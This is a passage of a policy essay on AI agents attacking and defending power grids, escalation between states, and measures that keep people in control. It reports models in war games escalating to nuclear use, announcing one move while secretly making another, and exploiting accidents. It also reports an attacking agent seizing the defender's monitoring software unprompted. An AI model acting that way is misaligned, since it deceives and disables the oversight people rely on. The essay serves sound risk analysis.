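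The danger came from teams that could hack the enemy's system. In the invasion scenario, 21 per cent of those with no weakness of their own used nuclear weapons, as did 11 per cent of those that were also vulnerable. Each group had at most about 29 teams, so 21 per cent is around six teams. Some of the vulnerable teams handed launch authority to lower-ranking officers or to machines, which could make an accidental launch more likely.

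The players in the game didn't have to make decisions during an actual blackout, and they knew exactly which system was at risk. Leaders in a real crisis might not know how far an intrusion went or who was behind it. In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Schneider discusses three routes from hacking to nuclear use: deliberate escalation, inadvertent escalation and accident. Her game is most reassuring about a deliberate first strike driven by fear, and less reassuring about inadvertent escalation and accidents.

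In its 2018 nuclear review, the Pentagon said that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons after a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack", including one on civilian infrastructure. Shortly before the review's release, Kreps and Schneider argued that the American public would see nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack as excessive, so adversaries might not believe the threat. If they don't believe it, it can't deter them, but it may still limit what a president feels able to do after an attack.

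### When an attack replaces force, and when it invites it

A grid attack is most likely to replace force when the attacker's leaders want a way out of a crisis and need to show their own public that they did something. *Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* (2026) reports experiments in which people accepted even brief, inconsequential cyberattacks as fulfilling a leader's threat of force. A leader might therefore satisfy the public with a blackout too small to hurt anyone, or with a cyberattack that does not touch the grid. This is the best argument against choosing the grid, since a less dangerous target would serve the same purpose.

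The victim must also be willing to let the matter rest. Deniability may help, but less than attackers hope. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) argue that retaliation is more likely but milder when the attacker can deny responsibility. After a grid attack, the two states could end up carrying out a series of small reprisals against each other's utilities, each of which could go wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether an attack that the attacker can undo is safer. Herbert Lin and Max Smeets think it may encourage a rival to give way, because the rival knows that the previous situation can be restored. Fischerkeller thinks an attacker that can easily restore the power looks half-hearted, which may lead a determined opponent to push harder. He expects Chinese leaders in particular to read it as weakness. His argument comes from Cold War bargaining theory rather than from cases, and Lin and Smeets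 have no grid crisis as evidence either. In practice, the attacker may not be able to restore the power, since it can close the breakers it opened but cannot reliably reverse a cascade.

The risk of a military response rises sharply if people die, if the outage lasts, or if it affects bases and ports while forces are moving. In the last case, the defender might be right to see the outage as the start of a war, because cutting power to a port just before troops embark would be a sensible first move. A government that waited to find out whether the outage was only a warning could lose the chance to send those troops.

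## What does machine speed add to the danger of escalation?

Machine speed adds to the danger mainly by taking away the time people need to notice a mistake, explain it to the other side or call a halt. It doesn't give governments a new reason to want a war, and leaders can still refuse to start one. The danger grows if leaders have promised automatic retaliation, or if they must judge a rival's intentions from moves that no person chose. The evidence for these claims consists of arguments, one small experiment with human players, and several experiments in which language models play governments.

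### Flash war

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other so quickly that the fighting escalates before people can control it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares the humans to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the general guidance but can't intervene in real time. A stock exchange can pause trading, as one did in the flash crash of 2010, but Scharre sees no good way to pause a war. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* explains that nobody has authority over both armies in the way an exchange has authority over its traders.

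A simple calculation separates escalation from speed. Suppose two automated systems answer each other's attacks, and each response is *r* times as severe as the one before. After *n* responses, the severity is:

starting severity × *r*ⁿ

If each response is 1.2 times as severe as the attack before it, twenty responses make the attacks about 38 times as severe. If each is 0.9 times as severe, the attacks shrink to about an eighth of their original severity. In this model, that ratio determines whether the exchange escalates, regardless of speed. But twenty responses take almost three weeks at one a day and twenty minutes at one a minute. Diplomats might well stop the slow exchange, but they would probably hear about the fast one only after it was over.

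The best objection is that an exchange inside computer networks is not yet a war. Someone still has to order missiles or troops into action, and ships take days to reach a strait however fast the software runs. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* concludes that no senior leader is likely to hand every decision to an algorithm in a crisis. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, note that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but that no known war has started by accident. Scharre also thinks it may take several decades before battles in general move too fast for people.

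This seems to rule out a literal flash war over a grid, provided that force outside the network still needs a human order. A weaker version of the danger remains, because leaders may have all week to decide but they start from whatever damage the agents did in the first twenty minutes. They may also rely on software to tell them what happened. Brown, Gould and Hamilton expect commanders under time pressure to defer to an AI system's judgement, so that human approval becomes a formality. CSIS is less worried, partly because few past crises have led to war, so a system that learned from them should treat war as unlikely. That depends on the system's training data, which a government would find hard to check during a blackout.

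### Moves that leaders did not choose

Governments in a crisis communicate partly through what they hold back. A state that cuts power to a port but not to the capital may be showing that it wants to limit the conflict. If an agent chose the targets, the rival can't tell whether the agent was ordered to spare the capital or failed to break into its grid. The same problem makes accidents look deliberate. If an agent switches off a hospital's substation by mistake, the victims can't tell from the outage that it was a mistake.

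Overestimating damage can turn a cautious policy into an escalating one. Suppose both sides program their systems to answer each attack with 90 per cent of the force they received, so that the attacks should weaken over time. If each side overestimates the damage it has suffered by 30 per cent, *r* is actually 0.9 × 1.3, or 1.17. After twenty responses, the attacks are about 23 times as severe as the first.

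People are also better than AI systems at following vague orders. Scharre points out that a commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and trust them to work out what this means in a given situation. He doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way, though he accepts that they might.

On the other hand, a government can announce the rules its machines follow, such as never touching hospitals, dams or nuclear sites. A fixed rule may be easier to predict than a frightened president. A 2023 CSIS experiment gives this idea some support. Researchers asked 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security to manage a fictional crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. As in an ordinary war game, the players chose from a menu of responses while the rival kept escalating. The researchers varied only whether the players knew how advanced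 the rival's military AI was.

Knowing about the rival's AI made no significant difference to how likely the players thought nuclear escalation was. But when the rival launched widespread conventional strikes, players who knew about its AI chose limited strikes in return, while those who didn't know chose stronger ones. Some players in the second group wanted to "escalate to de-escalate", hoping a hard blow would make up for their ignorance. The players discussed their choices in groups, so a few persuasive people could have produced the difference. The rival also followed a script, so it could not respond to restraint.

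Announced rules also have practical weaknesses. The rival has to believe them but can't inspect a secret agent to check. A published list of forbidden targets would show the rival where to hide its military equipment. The objection is strongest for a few simple limits that software outside the agent enforces, and weaker for an agent that uses its own judgement.

### A reason to break in early

In a 2021 study for CSET, Wyatt Hoffman argues that defences based on machine learning could push both sides to intrude on each other before a crisis starts. A machine-learning system can have flaws in how it classifies its inputs. These are harder to fix than ordinary software flaws, which can be patched, because researchers have found that training a system to resist one form of deception can leave it open to another. To deceive such a system reliably, an attacker needs to know its particular weaknesses.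 The best way to learn them may be to steal a copy, or to get into the developer's network and plant a flaw during training.

Defenders have a matching motive to break into the attacker's network. If they can't protect the system against every deception, they need to know which ones the attacker has prepared. Each government could regard its own intrusion as a precaution and the other's as preparation for an attack, because the stolen information would be useful for both purposes.

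In a crisis, the information might not stay useful for long. If a utility retrains its defending agent, a weakness the attacker spent a year finding may disappear overnight. This would add to the pressure Healey and Jervis describe to use hidden access before the other side removes it. Hoffman presents his study as a forecast of what could happen, and wrote it before language-model agents could run whole attacks. Agents that can probe a defence and adapt on the spot might need less advance knowledge, which would weaken his argument.

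Striking first is less attractive if the victim can recover quickly. A utility with spare equipment, independent control systems and crews who can close breakers by hand might restore a port's power before the attacker's troops could take advantage of the outage. Thomas Schelling, an economist and influential Cold War nuclear strategist, held that a military balance is stable when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. A blackout rarely destroys that ability, because armed forces have backup power and weapons outside the affected area. Governments have also seldom attacked merely because they expected an attack. Horowitz and colleagues cite the political scientist Dan Reiter, who found only three such wars between states since 1816.

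Fast repair lowers what an attacker gains by cutting the power, but an attacker that wants to keep the option still has a motive to intrude, because it needs to learn about the defences beforehand. Hoffman's argument therefore explains growing suspicion in peacetime better than it predicts a sudden first strike.

### Stray agents and slow attribution

An agent can also end up in a system its owners wanted it to avoid. Power companies share suppliers, communications links and software with military bases, and an agent looking for another route into a substation might follow one of those connections. If it ended up in an air-defence network, the escalation could be accidental or inadvertent, depending on how it got there, but the victims would have little reason to care about the distinction while trying to remove the agent.

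Malware has spread beyond its intended targets before. In 2017, NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and stopped work at companies such as the Danish shipping line Maersk. It did not use AI and had no way to detect that it had spread too far.

The victim of an attack has to work out who is responsible. The United States took two months to confirm that hackers had caused Ukraine's 2015 blackout, whereas two AI agents could finish their contest before investigators had secured the first computer. In the following days, a third country or a criminal group could attack another utility, knowing that the victim would probably blame its main rival.

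Attackers can also plant false evidence. In February 2018, hackers disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that imitated North Korean code. Researchers exposed the forgery about a month later, and American prosecutors eventually charged officers from the same Russian unit they held responsible for the 2015 blackout. A month is quick for such an investigation but very slow for a standoff. AI agents may make it even harder to identify the attacker, because two states using the same freely available model could leave similar traces without trying to.

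But developers can restrict where an attack takes effect. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, spread to about 100,000 computers. It sabotaged machinery only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, so almost all infections caused no physical damage. Developers could similarly block an agent from sending commands to anything outside an approved list.

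A list of forbidden actions is limited by what its writers know. Stuxnet followed fixed instructions, while an AI agent invents new steps. In the network contests that Balassone and colleagues ran, the attacking agent repeatedly took over the defender's monitoring software without being told to. Its developers could forbid that in future, but they would find it harder to forbid switching off a civilian substation that also supplies a missile base if nobody on the attacking side knew about the base.

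As for attribution, a slow answer is dangerous mainly if leaders feel they can't wait for it, for instance because troops are already moving.

### A threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling explained why a government might find a loss of control useful. Nobody believes a leader who threatens to start a nuclear war over an island, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. But the leader can believably take a small risk of war, for example by sending warships into a crowded strait where a nervous captain might fire. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Neither side chooses war, and each hopes the other will find the risk unbearable first.

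An AI agent in a rival's grid could serve the same purpose. A government might admit that it has released one, that the blackouts could spread and that it can't fully predict what the agent will do next. Such an admission would normally be embarrassing, but here it makes the threat work.

A government that reasons this way needs some idea of the odds. Suppose it values making its rival back down at 1 and expects a war to cost it 50. If it thinks the rival will yield unless war comes first, and *p* is the chance of war, the risk is worth running when:

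(1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 50

This is true when *p* is below 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. If both governments think the chance is 1 per cent and it is really 10 per cent, both will stay in a contest they would leave if they knew the truth. If they overestimated the chance, they would give up early, so ignorance does not always increase the danger. But because governments that overestimate the chance drop out, the contests that continue will tend to be those in which both sides have underestimated it.

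Neither side can forecast how far an outage will spread, so neither has much to base an estimate on. The attacker and the defender might each have part of the information needed to predict the spread, but neither would want to share it.

The strongest objection is that the rival will give in only if doing so ends the danger, so the government that made the threat must be able to call the agent off. But if it can, the rival may suspect that the loss of control was never real. Stopping the agent is also hard to verify. Warships can leave a strait in full view, but a government can't easily prove that every copy of a hidden agent has stopped. A government that announces the agent also alerts the defender to start looking for it.

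### Retaliation without an order

A government could instead promise that its machines will strike back automatically. The aim is to make retaliation certain, so that an attacker can't hope that frightened or divided leaders will do nothing. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to be most tempted by risky automation when they fear losing their ability to retaliate. They add that a state might automate nuclear launches, or threaten to, because it expects a bargaining advantage. Later experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more believable because people have less control over them.

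The risk is that an automated system will act on a false alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Ground radar showed nothing. He correctly reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. Scharre uses the case to argue that an automated system would have done what it was programmed to do. A modern language model might well flag a five-missile attack as implausible, but a government would have to trust it to do so every time.

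False alarms would be much more common on a grid, because grids often fail without an attack. Carreras and colleagues counted an average of about 28 blackouts a year in North America. If an automatic system mistook one in a hundred of them for an attack, it would retaliate against an innocent country about once every three and a half years. To average more than a century between such mistakes, it would have to be wrong less than once in 2,800 blackouts. These figures assume that each blackout is a separate test and that the system has no other evidence. But the most useful evidence, from the utility's own computers, is also what an attacker or a hasty defending agent is most likely to have damaged.

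### Language models that play governments

Several researchers have tested how AI systems behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional nations, all run by the same model. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, ten times each, in a neutral world, after an invasion and after a cyberattack. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike.

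No model significantly reduced its escalation over the 14 days in any of the three settings, and some runs escalated suddenly for no clear reason. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 per cent. Starting with a cyberattack made surprisingly little difference. Compared with the neutral setting, it raised the average score of two of the four safety-trained models and lowered that of the other two.

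These models are now very old, and *Escalation Risks* is mainly useful as the start of a line of research. Later work shows how much its results depended on the set-up. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral version with one small model. When they told it to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Making its choices less random reduced the score by up to 48 per cent. Even so, the simulated crises became more severe over time.

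*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a harsher game, with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash leading two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No player ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent backed down only 25 per cent of the time.

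Deadlines changed the results dramatically. In the 18 games between different models, the wins were:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was cautious when it had plenty of turns left and became far more aggressive when it was about to lose. A model that passes a safety test in a slow scenario may therefore behave differently in one with a time limit. Payne notes that each deadline came with its own story, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario. The deadline also limited only the number of turns, and the models had as long as before to think about each one, so the game did not test machine speed itself.

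Payne also included accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only that player knew this was an accident. The set-up resembles a grid attack that spreads too far. Some models planned to exploit the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Gemini made unpredictability part of its strategy in 29 per cent of its turns, much as Schelling's theory would suggest, but won only a third of its games.

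Accidents complicate the game's headline results. They happened 46 times and caused two of the three full-scale nuclear wars. In the LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critic points out that the accidents only ever made actions more severe. A real grid attack can also do less than the attacker intended. The rules also favoured aggression by giving territory to the side that escalated further in a turn.

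Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that such games provide data about language models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They find the models' aggression unsurprising, since strategists publish much about threats and resolve and relatively little about how to accept defeat. If they are right, governments could partly correct the problem by changing the models' training and instructions.

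Models look more restrained when nobody asks them to win. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy and collected about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. Each model answered every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This inconsistency undermines the hope that automated forces would be more predictable than people, at least if a language model makes the choices.

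Small changes in wording also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models to win a game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the victim could not retaliate. When the two sides were evenly matched, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. The exact rates mean little outside this game, which rewarded launching and mentioned no civilians. The difference between languages is harder to dismiss, because the English and Japanese instructions had the same content.

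In these experiments, the models read descriptions of a crisis and picked moves from a list. None of them acted inside a network. A utility's defending agent would never have the option of a nuclear strike. Its dangerous choices would be smaller, such as whether to cut one more data link or follow an intruder into a foreign computer, and nobody has published comparable figures for those choices.

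The inconsistency may still carry over, and it would matter more for network agents than for one advising a president. Suppose a state runs 50 copies of an agent in 50 utilities, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing something its owners would consider reckless. If the copies act independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. A president's staff can discard a strange recommendation, but when an agent acts without approval, nobody has the chance to reject the action beforehand.

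## What could keep people in control?

People can keep some control over a contest on a grid by limiting beforehand what software can do. Physical measures, such as equipment that ignores dangerous commands and crews who can operate a substation by hand, are the most dependable because they still help if the defending agent loses. Agreements between states are the least dependable because no government can check what software its rival has hidden. Most other measures are still guidance or proposals.

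| Measure | What it reduces | Main cost | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interlocks | Lasting damage to equipment | Site visits to change a setting | Established technology |
| Network isolation and manual operation | The attacker's reach, the length of an outage | Staff, and a poorer view of the grid | Official guidance, not binding |
| Power islands | The spread of a cascade | Planned blackouts where power is short | A proposal |
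| Limits on defending agents | Outages the defender causes itself | Slower response to some attacks | General guidance |
| Federal coordination | Confusion about who decides | Some independence for companies and agencies | Partly in place |
| Agreements between states | Attacks and misunderstandings | Giving up an option the rival may keep | A voluntary norm and some hotlines |

### Equipment that software cannot override

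An interlock is a device that physically blocks a dangerous action. For example, a hard-wired interlock can stop a breaker from connecting a generator that is out of step with the grid, whatever command arrives from the control room.

Idaho National Laboratory promotes this approach as cyber-informed engineering. These controls act on the equipment rather than the digital layer that ordinary cybersecurity defends, and they can limit the harm after a hacker has got in. The laboratory's engineers prefer them to written policies and procedures, which it describes as cheaper but less effective.

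Low-tech sensors can also help people stay in control. Buntz (2018), in *Giving Low-Tech, Industrial-Grade Cyber Defense Its Due*, asks whether vibration sensors with no software could have partly thwarted Stuxnet. The malware showed operators normal readings, but it could not have altered the readings of a sensor that was not connected to a computer.

Interlocks mainly affect how long a blackout lasts. If the equipment survives, engineers may restore power the same day. Stockton (2018), in *Resilience for Grid Security Emergencies*, warns that attacks destroying many large transformers could leave much of the United States without power for weeks or even months. But an interlock won't stop an agent from blacking out a town by opening breakers that are safe to open. It also applies whatever the reason for a command, so a badly designed one could block an operator's emergency action.

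### Cutting the computers off

A utility can also disconnect its OT from every other network and run the grid without outside links. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), with American and other partners, gives a five-step plan for an imaginary transmission company:

1. Stop people who work remotely from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop remote access from inside the company's own sites.
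3. Cut all links between OT and other networks.
4. Cut the less important links to other organisations' OT.
5. Isolate the most important systems completely.

The company decides in advance what will trigger each step of the plan, and keeps a paper copy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) sets a target of three months in isolation without losing critical services. The American version, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced in May 2026, calls for "weeks to months", according to Cybersecurity Dive. The American guidance is not binding, but Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) predicts that regulators and courts will ask about it after an incident.

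Isolation blocks an attacker who has not yet got in. It could also weaken an agent already inside by cutting its access to a large AI model running elsewhere. But it cuts the agent off from its owners too, so if the attacking government changed its mind, it couldn't tell the agent to stop. An agent instructed to act on its own would carry on until the defenders found it. Defenders therefore have good reason to isolate early and search thoroughly, and attackers have reason not to leave such agents behind.

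Isolated systems are harder to run. Staff have to do by hand what computers used to do automatically, security updates stop arriving, and people carry data in on memory sticks that may be infected. A grid is spread over thousands of square miles, and its sites often communicate over telephone companies' lines. The Australian agency accepts that complete physical isolation may not be feasible for organisations with such scattered sites, and recommends strong encryption on the links they must keep. It also advises companies to test the isolation of all their vital systems at the same time, because testing one at a time can miss a shared dependency, such as a clock or login service on the office network.

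Operating the grid manually requires crews at the substations. If 300 substations lose power and a utility has 60 crews, each crew has five to visit. At an hour and a half per visit, including travel, the last substations regain power after seven and a half hours. That delay is tolerable after a blackout, but the crews can't stay at all 300 sites to keep an intruder from opening the breakers again, so they would have to disable remote control before leaving.

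### Splitting the grid into islands

Unlike network isolation, which separates computers, islanding separates power lines. In July 2026, Stockton proposed dividing the American grid into large islands when a cascading failure is about to begin, so that it cannot spread from one island to the next. He stresses that islanding does not stop malware from moving between utilities.

The islands would follow the borders of existing balancing authorities, the organisations that keep supply and demand matched in each part of the grid. The United States has 64 of them. A few high-voltage tie lines connect each one to its neighbours, so operators could turn its territory into an island by opening the breakers on those lines. Its staff already know the local equipment and balance local supply and demand every day.

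Some authorities are too small to survive alone because they have few generators, little inertia and hardly any spare equipment. Stockton would combine them into larger islands, such as a single island for the ten authorities on the Florida peninsula. There would be a little over a dozen islands, plus an area in the Mountain West that needs more study. Each island should be able to keep running after losing its most important generator or line. In normal times the whole grid would stay connected.

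This would cost far less than building thousands of microgrids, since the islands would use existing power stations. Part of the idea is already in use in Florida, where an automatic scheme separates the peninsula from the rest of the Eastern Interconnection in a severe disturbance.

The weakness of islands is that they can't import power. California depends heavily on electricity from other states, and its island would never have enough for everyone. Managers would have to choose which customers to cut off, perhaps in a heatwave. Washington, D.C., uses about 83 times as much energy as it produces, so it could only be part of a much larger island. Stockton puts it in the territory of PJM, an authority that serves 67 million people. But an island that big could suffer its own cascading failure, and Stockton suggests that the largest authorities should plan to split further if necessary.

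The transmission operators Stockton interviewed mostly disliked the idea of islanding. One told him that "islanding goes totally against" the way interconnected systems protect each other. The 1965 blackout partly supports their view. Operators on Long Island cut their link to New York City to save their own system, but it failed anyway, and the city lost the power Long Island had been sending.

Islanding would reduce the danger that comes from chance, because a failure could spread only to the edge of an island. It would do less against an attacker who hit many islands directly. Stockton worries that utilities everywhere may use equipment with the same flaw, which would let an attacker cause outages as widespread as those from a cascade without needing one. Islanding alone will achieve less if AI agents get better at such attacks.

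### Too late, or for nothing?

The hardest question is when to separate. Stockton compares two triggers, and both have serious problems.

The first possible trigger is the condition of the grid. Relays on the tie lines would open automatically when voltage, frequency or power flow reached a dangerous level. This keeps the grid together for as long as possible and may avoid splitting it into islands at all. But nobody knows how to set such relays reliably. They would have to distinguish a violent swing that the grid can survive from one that it can't, and neighbouring islands would have to separate at almost the same instant to avoid destabilising each other. An attacker could also falsify the measurements that the relays use.

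Steve Naumann, a former utility executive, told Stockton that frequency might not fall far enough to trigger the relays before a cascade began. Spain's blackout supports his point, because frequency began its final drop only after the collapse could no longer be stopped.

The second trigger is a warning. Under the Federal Power Act, the president can declare a grid security emergency when an attack is under way or in "imminent danger" of happening, and the energy secretary can then give power companies almost any order needed to protect the grid. With a warning, operators could separate calmly while their computers and telephones still worked. But the warning might never come, or the president might hesitate to black out part of California over an attack that had not happened yet. An enemy could also fake the warning or the order. One former regulator feared that a president might split the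 whole grid with a social media post.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how deception works here. Suppose that separating costs a tenth as much as the national blackout it would prevent. Separation is then worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 10 per cent. Suppose also that 5 per cent of crises lead to such an attack, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm in 90 per cent of those crises and in 10 per cent of the others. After an alarm, the chance of an attack is:

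(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32 per cent

The president should therefore separate the grid, although about two times in three the separation will prove unnecessary. Now suppose an enemy learns to fake the signs of an attack, so that half of the harmless crises raise an alarm. The chance of a real attack after an alarm falls to about 9 per cent, and the president should ignore the alarm. The enemy can gain at first because the country responds to false alarms by cutting off its own customers, and later because the country's leaders stop responding to alarms.

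Stockton's answer is to issue orders in phases. As a crisis develops, the government would first order steps that utilities already take before a hurricane:

1. Start extra power stations, including coal plants that need more than twelve hours, and bring lines back from maintenance.
2. If the risk grows, prepare to operate without the usual supervisory software, and confirm which tie lines to open and which customers to cut off.
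3. Just before separation, gradually reduce imports and cut demand in areas that are short of power.
4. Open the last breakers.

Most of the early steps barely disturb customers. Stockton's 2018 study calls these "no-regrets" measures. By the calculation above, they are worth taking on much weaker evidence than the final step because they do much less harm. A false alarm that led only to the first phase would waste some coal.

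He prefers a hybrid in which operators split the grid when warned of an attack, and automatic relays split it if the attack comes as a surprise. The drawback is that the country would sometimes split a grid that could have been saved.

None of this is ready. Since soon after Congress created emergency orders in December 2015, the Department of Energy and the industry have discussed using them to restore power, but not to protect the grid beforehand. Utilities can't fully rehearse splitting the grid into islands without cutting off customers. They also fear lawsuits, which industry staff called a "showstopping" problem. After Pacific Gas & Electric cut power in 2019 to prevent wildfires, customers sought $2.5 billion in damages. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims, but state rules had authorised those cuts, and Stockton wants Congress to give utilities similar protection for islanding.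 Reconnecting the islands is also delicate, because joining two that are out of step can damage equipment and black out both.

### Is this like launching missiles on warning?

Nuclear planners have faced a version of this dilemma since the 1960s. A country that waits for enemy warheads to land may lose the missiles it needs to retaliate, but one that launches on warning may start a nuclear war because of a faulty sensor. With both nuclear weapons and power grids, waiting for certainty looks safer but may leave people with no decision to make.

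Mistakenly islanding a grid has very different consequences from mistakenly launching a missile, which can't be recalled and kills people in another country. Islanding hurts the country that does it, and operators can usually reconnect the grid, though this may take a while. Because islanding isn't an attack, the other side has no need to respond in kind. The decision to island can also be divided into stages, unlike the decision to launch.

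An attack on the grid, though, would be harder to detect in advance than a missile attack. Satellites and radar can detect a missile in flight, and warheads take about half an hour to travel between continents, but a hidden agent gives off no such signal before it acts. A warning about the grid would therefore mostly concern what an enemy intends, and evidence of intent is easier to fake than a missile.

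Islanding might also alarm the other side, because a government preparing to start a war would likewise cut its grid into pieces and stop its energy markets. Leaders could reduce this risk by explaining the step publicly and by practicing it openly in peacetime so that it looks familiar.

### What may a defending agent do alone?

The simplest way to stop a defending agent from causing a blackout is to give it no access to the breakers. In December 2025, Western cyber agencies, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, published joint advice on AI in industrial systems. Their *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* lists bypassing safety processes as one of the risks. Inside Telecom's *CISA, Five Eyes Partners Guidance on AI Integration in OT Systems* reports that the agencies want a person involved before an AI system does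 anything potentially dangerous, and failsafes to keep operations running if the system fails.

This leaves utilities to work out which actions are dangerous. One reasonable division would depend on where an action takes effect and how easily someone can undo it:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Block a suspicious login or connection in the office network | The agent |
| Cut the data link to one substation | The agent, for a few minutes, unless an engineer extends it |
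| Cut links to several substations | An engineer |
| Open a breaker or cut off customers | A certified operator, apart from existing relays |
| Touch a computer outside the company | Government officials, with legal authority |

The second row follows the N-1 rule, that a grid should survive the loss of any single component. If an agent can disable only one component at a time, the grid should normally survive its mistakes, although an attacker may already have disabled another. RAND's simulation also supports limiting the size of changes, since its AI operators did the most harm when they could make very large ones. Software outside the agent should enforce the limits, in case an intruder subverts the agent.

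The last row matters most for relations between states. Attackers often work through other people's hacked machines, so an agent that struck back could damage a hospital or a company in a neutral country. Even within the United States, the FBI got a court's permission before it removed Volt Typhoon's malware from routers. If an agent removed malware from machines abroad on its own initiative, that could look like an attack.

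An attacker can learn where these limits are and move fast enough to exploit each wait for approval. Waiting adds the least risk for breakers, because relays already deal with the fastest electrical dangers. It adds more for data links, where a delay of a few minutes can let the intruder get further.

### A pause needs both sides

In their article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose an automatic pause for military AI, similar to the one used in stock markets. Governments would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as the number of fighters, fronts and types of weapon. If the measure rose too quickly, every side's systems would suspend or reduce offensive action but continue surveillance so that commanders could see what was happening.

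A pause by one side could let the other win. In the five-step race between two agents described earlier, an attacker that makes 100 moves an hour wins about 3 per cent of the time against an equally fast defender. If the defender pauses for the first three minutes, the attacker has a 56 per cent chance of finishing all five steps before the defender resumes.

The defender can avoid most of this disadvantage by pausing only its riskiest actions. It could stop cutting links but keep watching and leave its existing blocks in place. An attacker can pause alone with less risk, because its target will probably not use the time to hurt it. But the attacker might lose its hidden access while it waits, and the target would have no way of knowing that it had paused.

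Brown and colleagues recognise that an aggressor might keep its actions just below the threshold, and they accept that defenders may lose some ground to avoid a larger war. A government whose capital has just lost power is unlikely to agree. Their measure would also work badly for a grid, since a blackout involves no troops and no front line, and the agents could finish before anyone had calculated it.

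### Who would be in charge in the United States?

In a large cyberattack, CISA would coordinate the civilian response, but it has no clear power to give other agencies orders. In CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, Andrew Faulhaber calls this a gap in command. The agencies would meet in a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which is meant to be an informal forum. Faulhaber recommends a stronger lead agency. He also recommends a physical operations centre, because an attack could disrupt the systems the agencies would use to talk to one another. The centre's staff would come from CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and local government.

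The president and the energy secretary have the clearest authority over the grid. Their emergency powers are broad, and the secretary can order power companies to act, but those powers don't extend to the gas pipelines, telephone companies and Canadian utilities that American power companies depend on. Private companies own most of the infrastructure, and Faulhaber notes that they usually have no duty to cooperate with the government.

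An operations centre could help a great deal in the hours after a contest, though it would not stop one that lasts a few minutes. In those hours, someone has to tell the president whether the blackout was an attack, whether the attack is still going on, and which parts of the blackout the defenders caused.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), focuses on preparation. It directed agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, including local utilities, get access to security tools and, where appropriate, the most advanced AI models. It also created a voluntary clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes. The order depends on available funding and does not specify what a defending agent may do without approval.

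The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, told S&P Global (2026) that fixes must now come as quickly as AI finds the flaws. Repairs to grid equipment often have to wait for a planned outage, so a small utility could have a long list of known weaknesses and no safe time to fix them. Even so, each repair leaves attackers with fewer ways in, and it doesn't depend on anyone making a fast decision in a crisis.

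### What states have agreed, and whether they would keep to it

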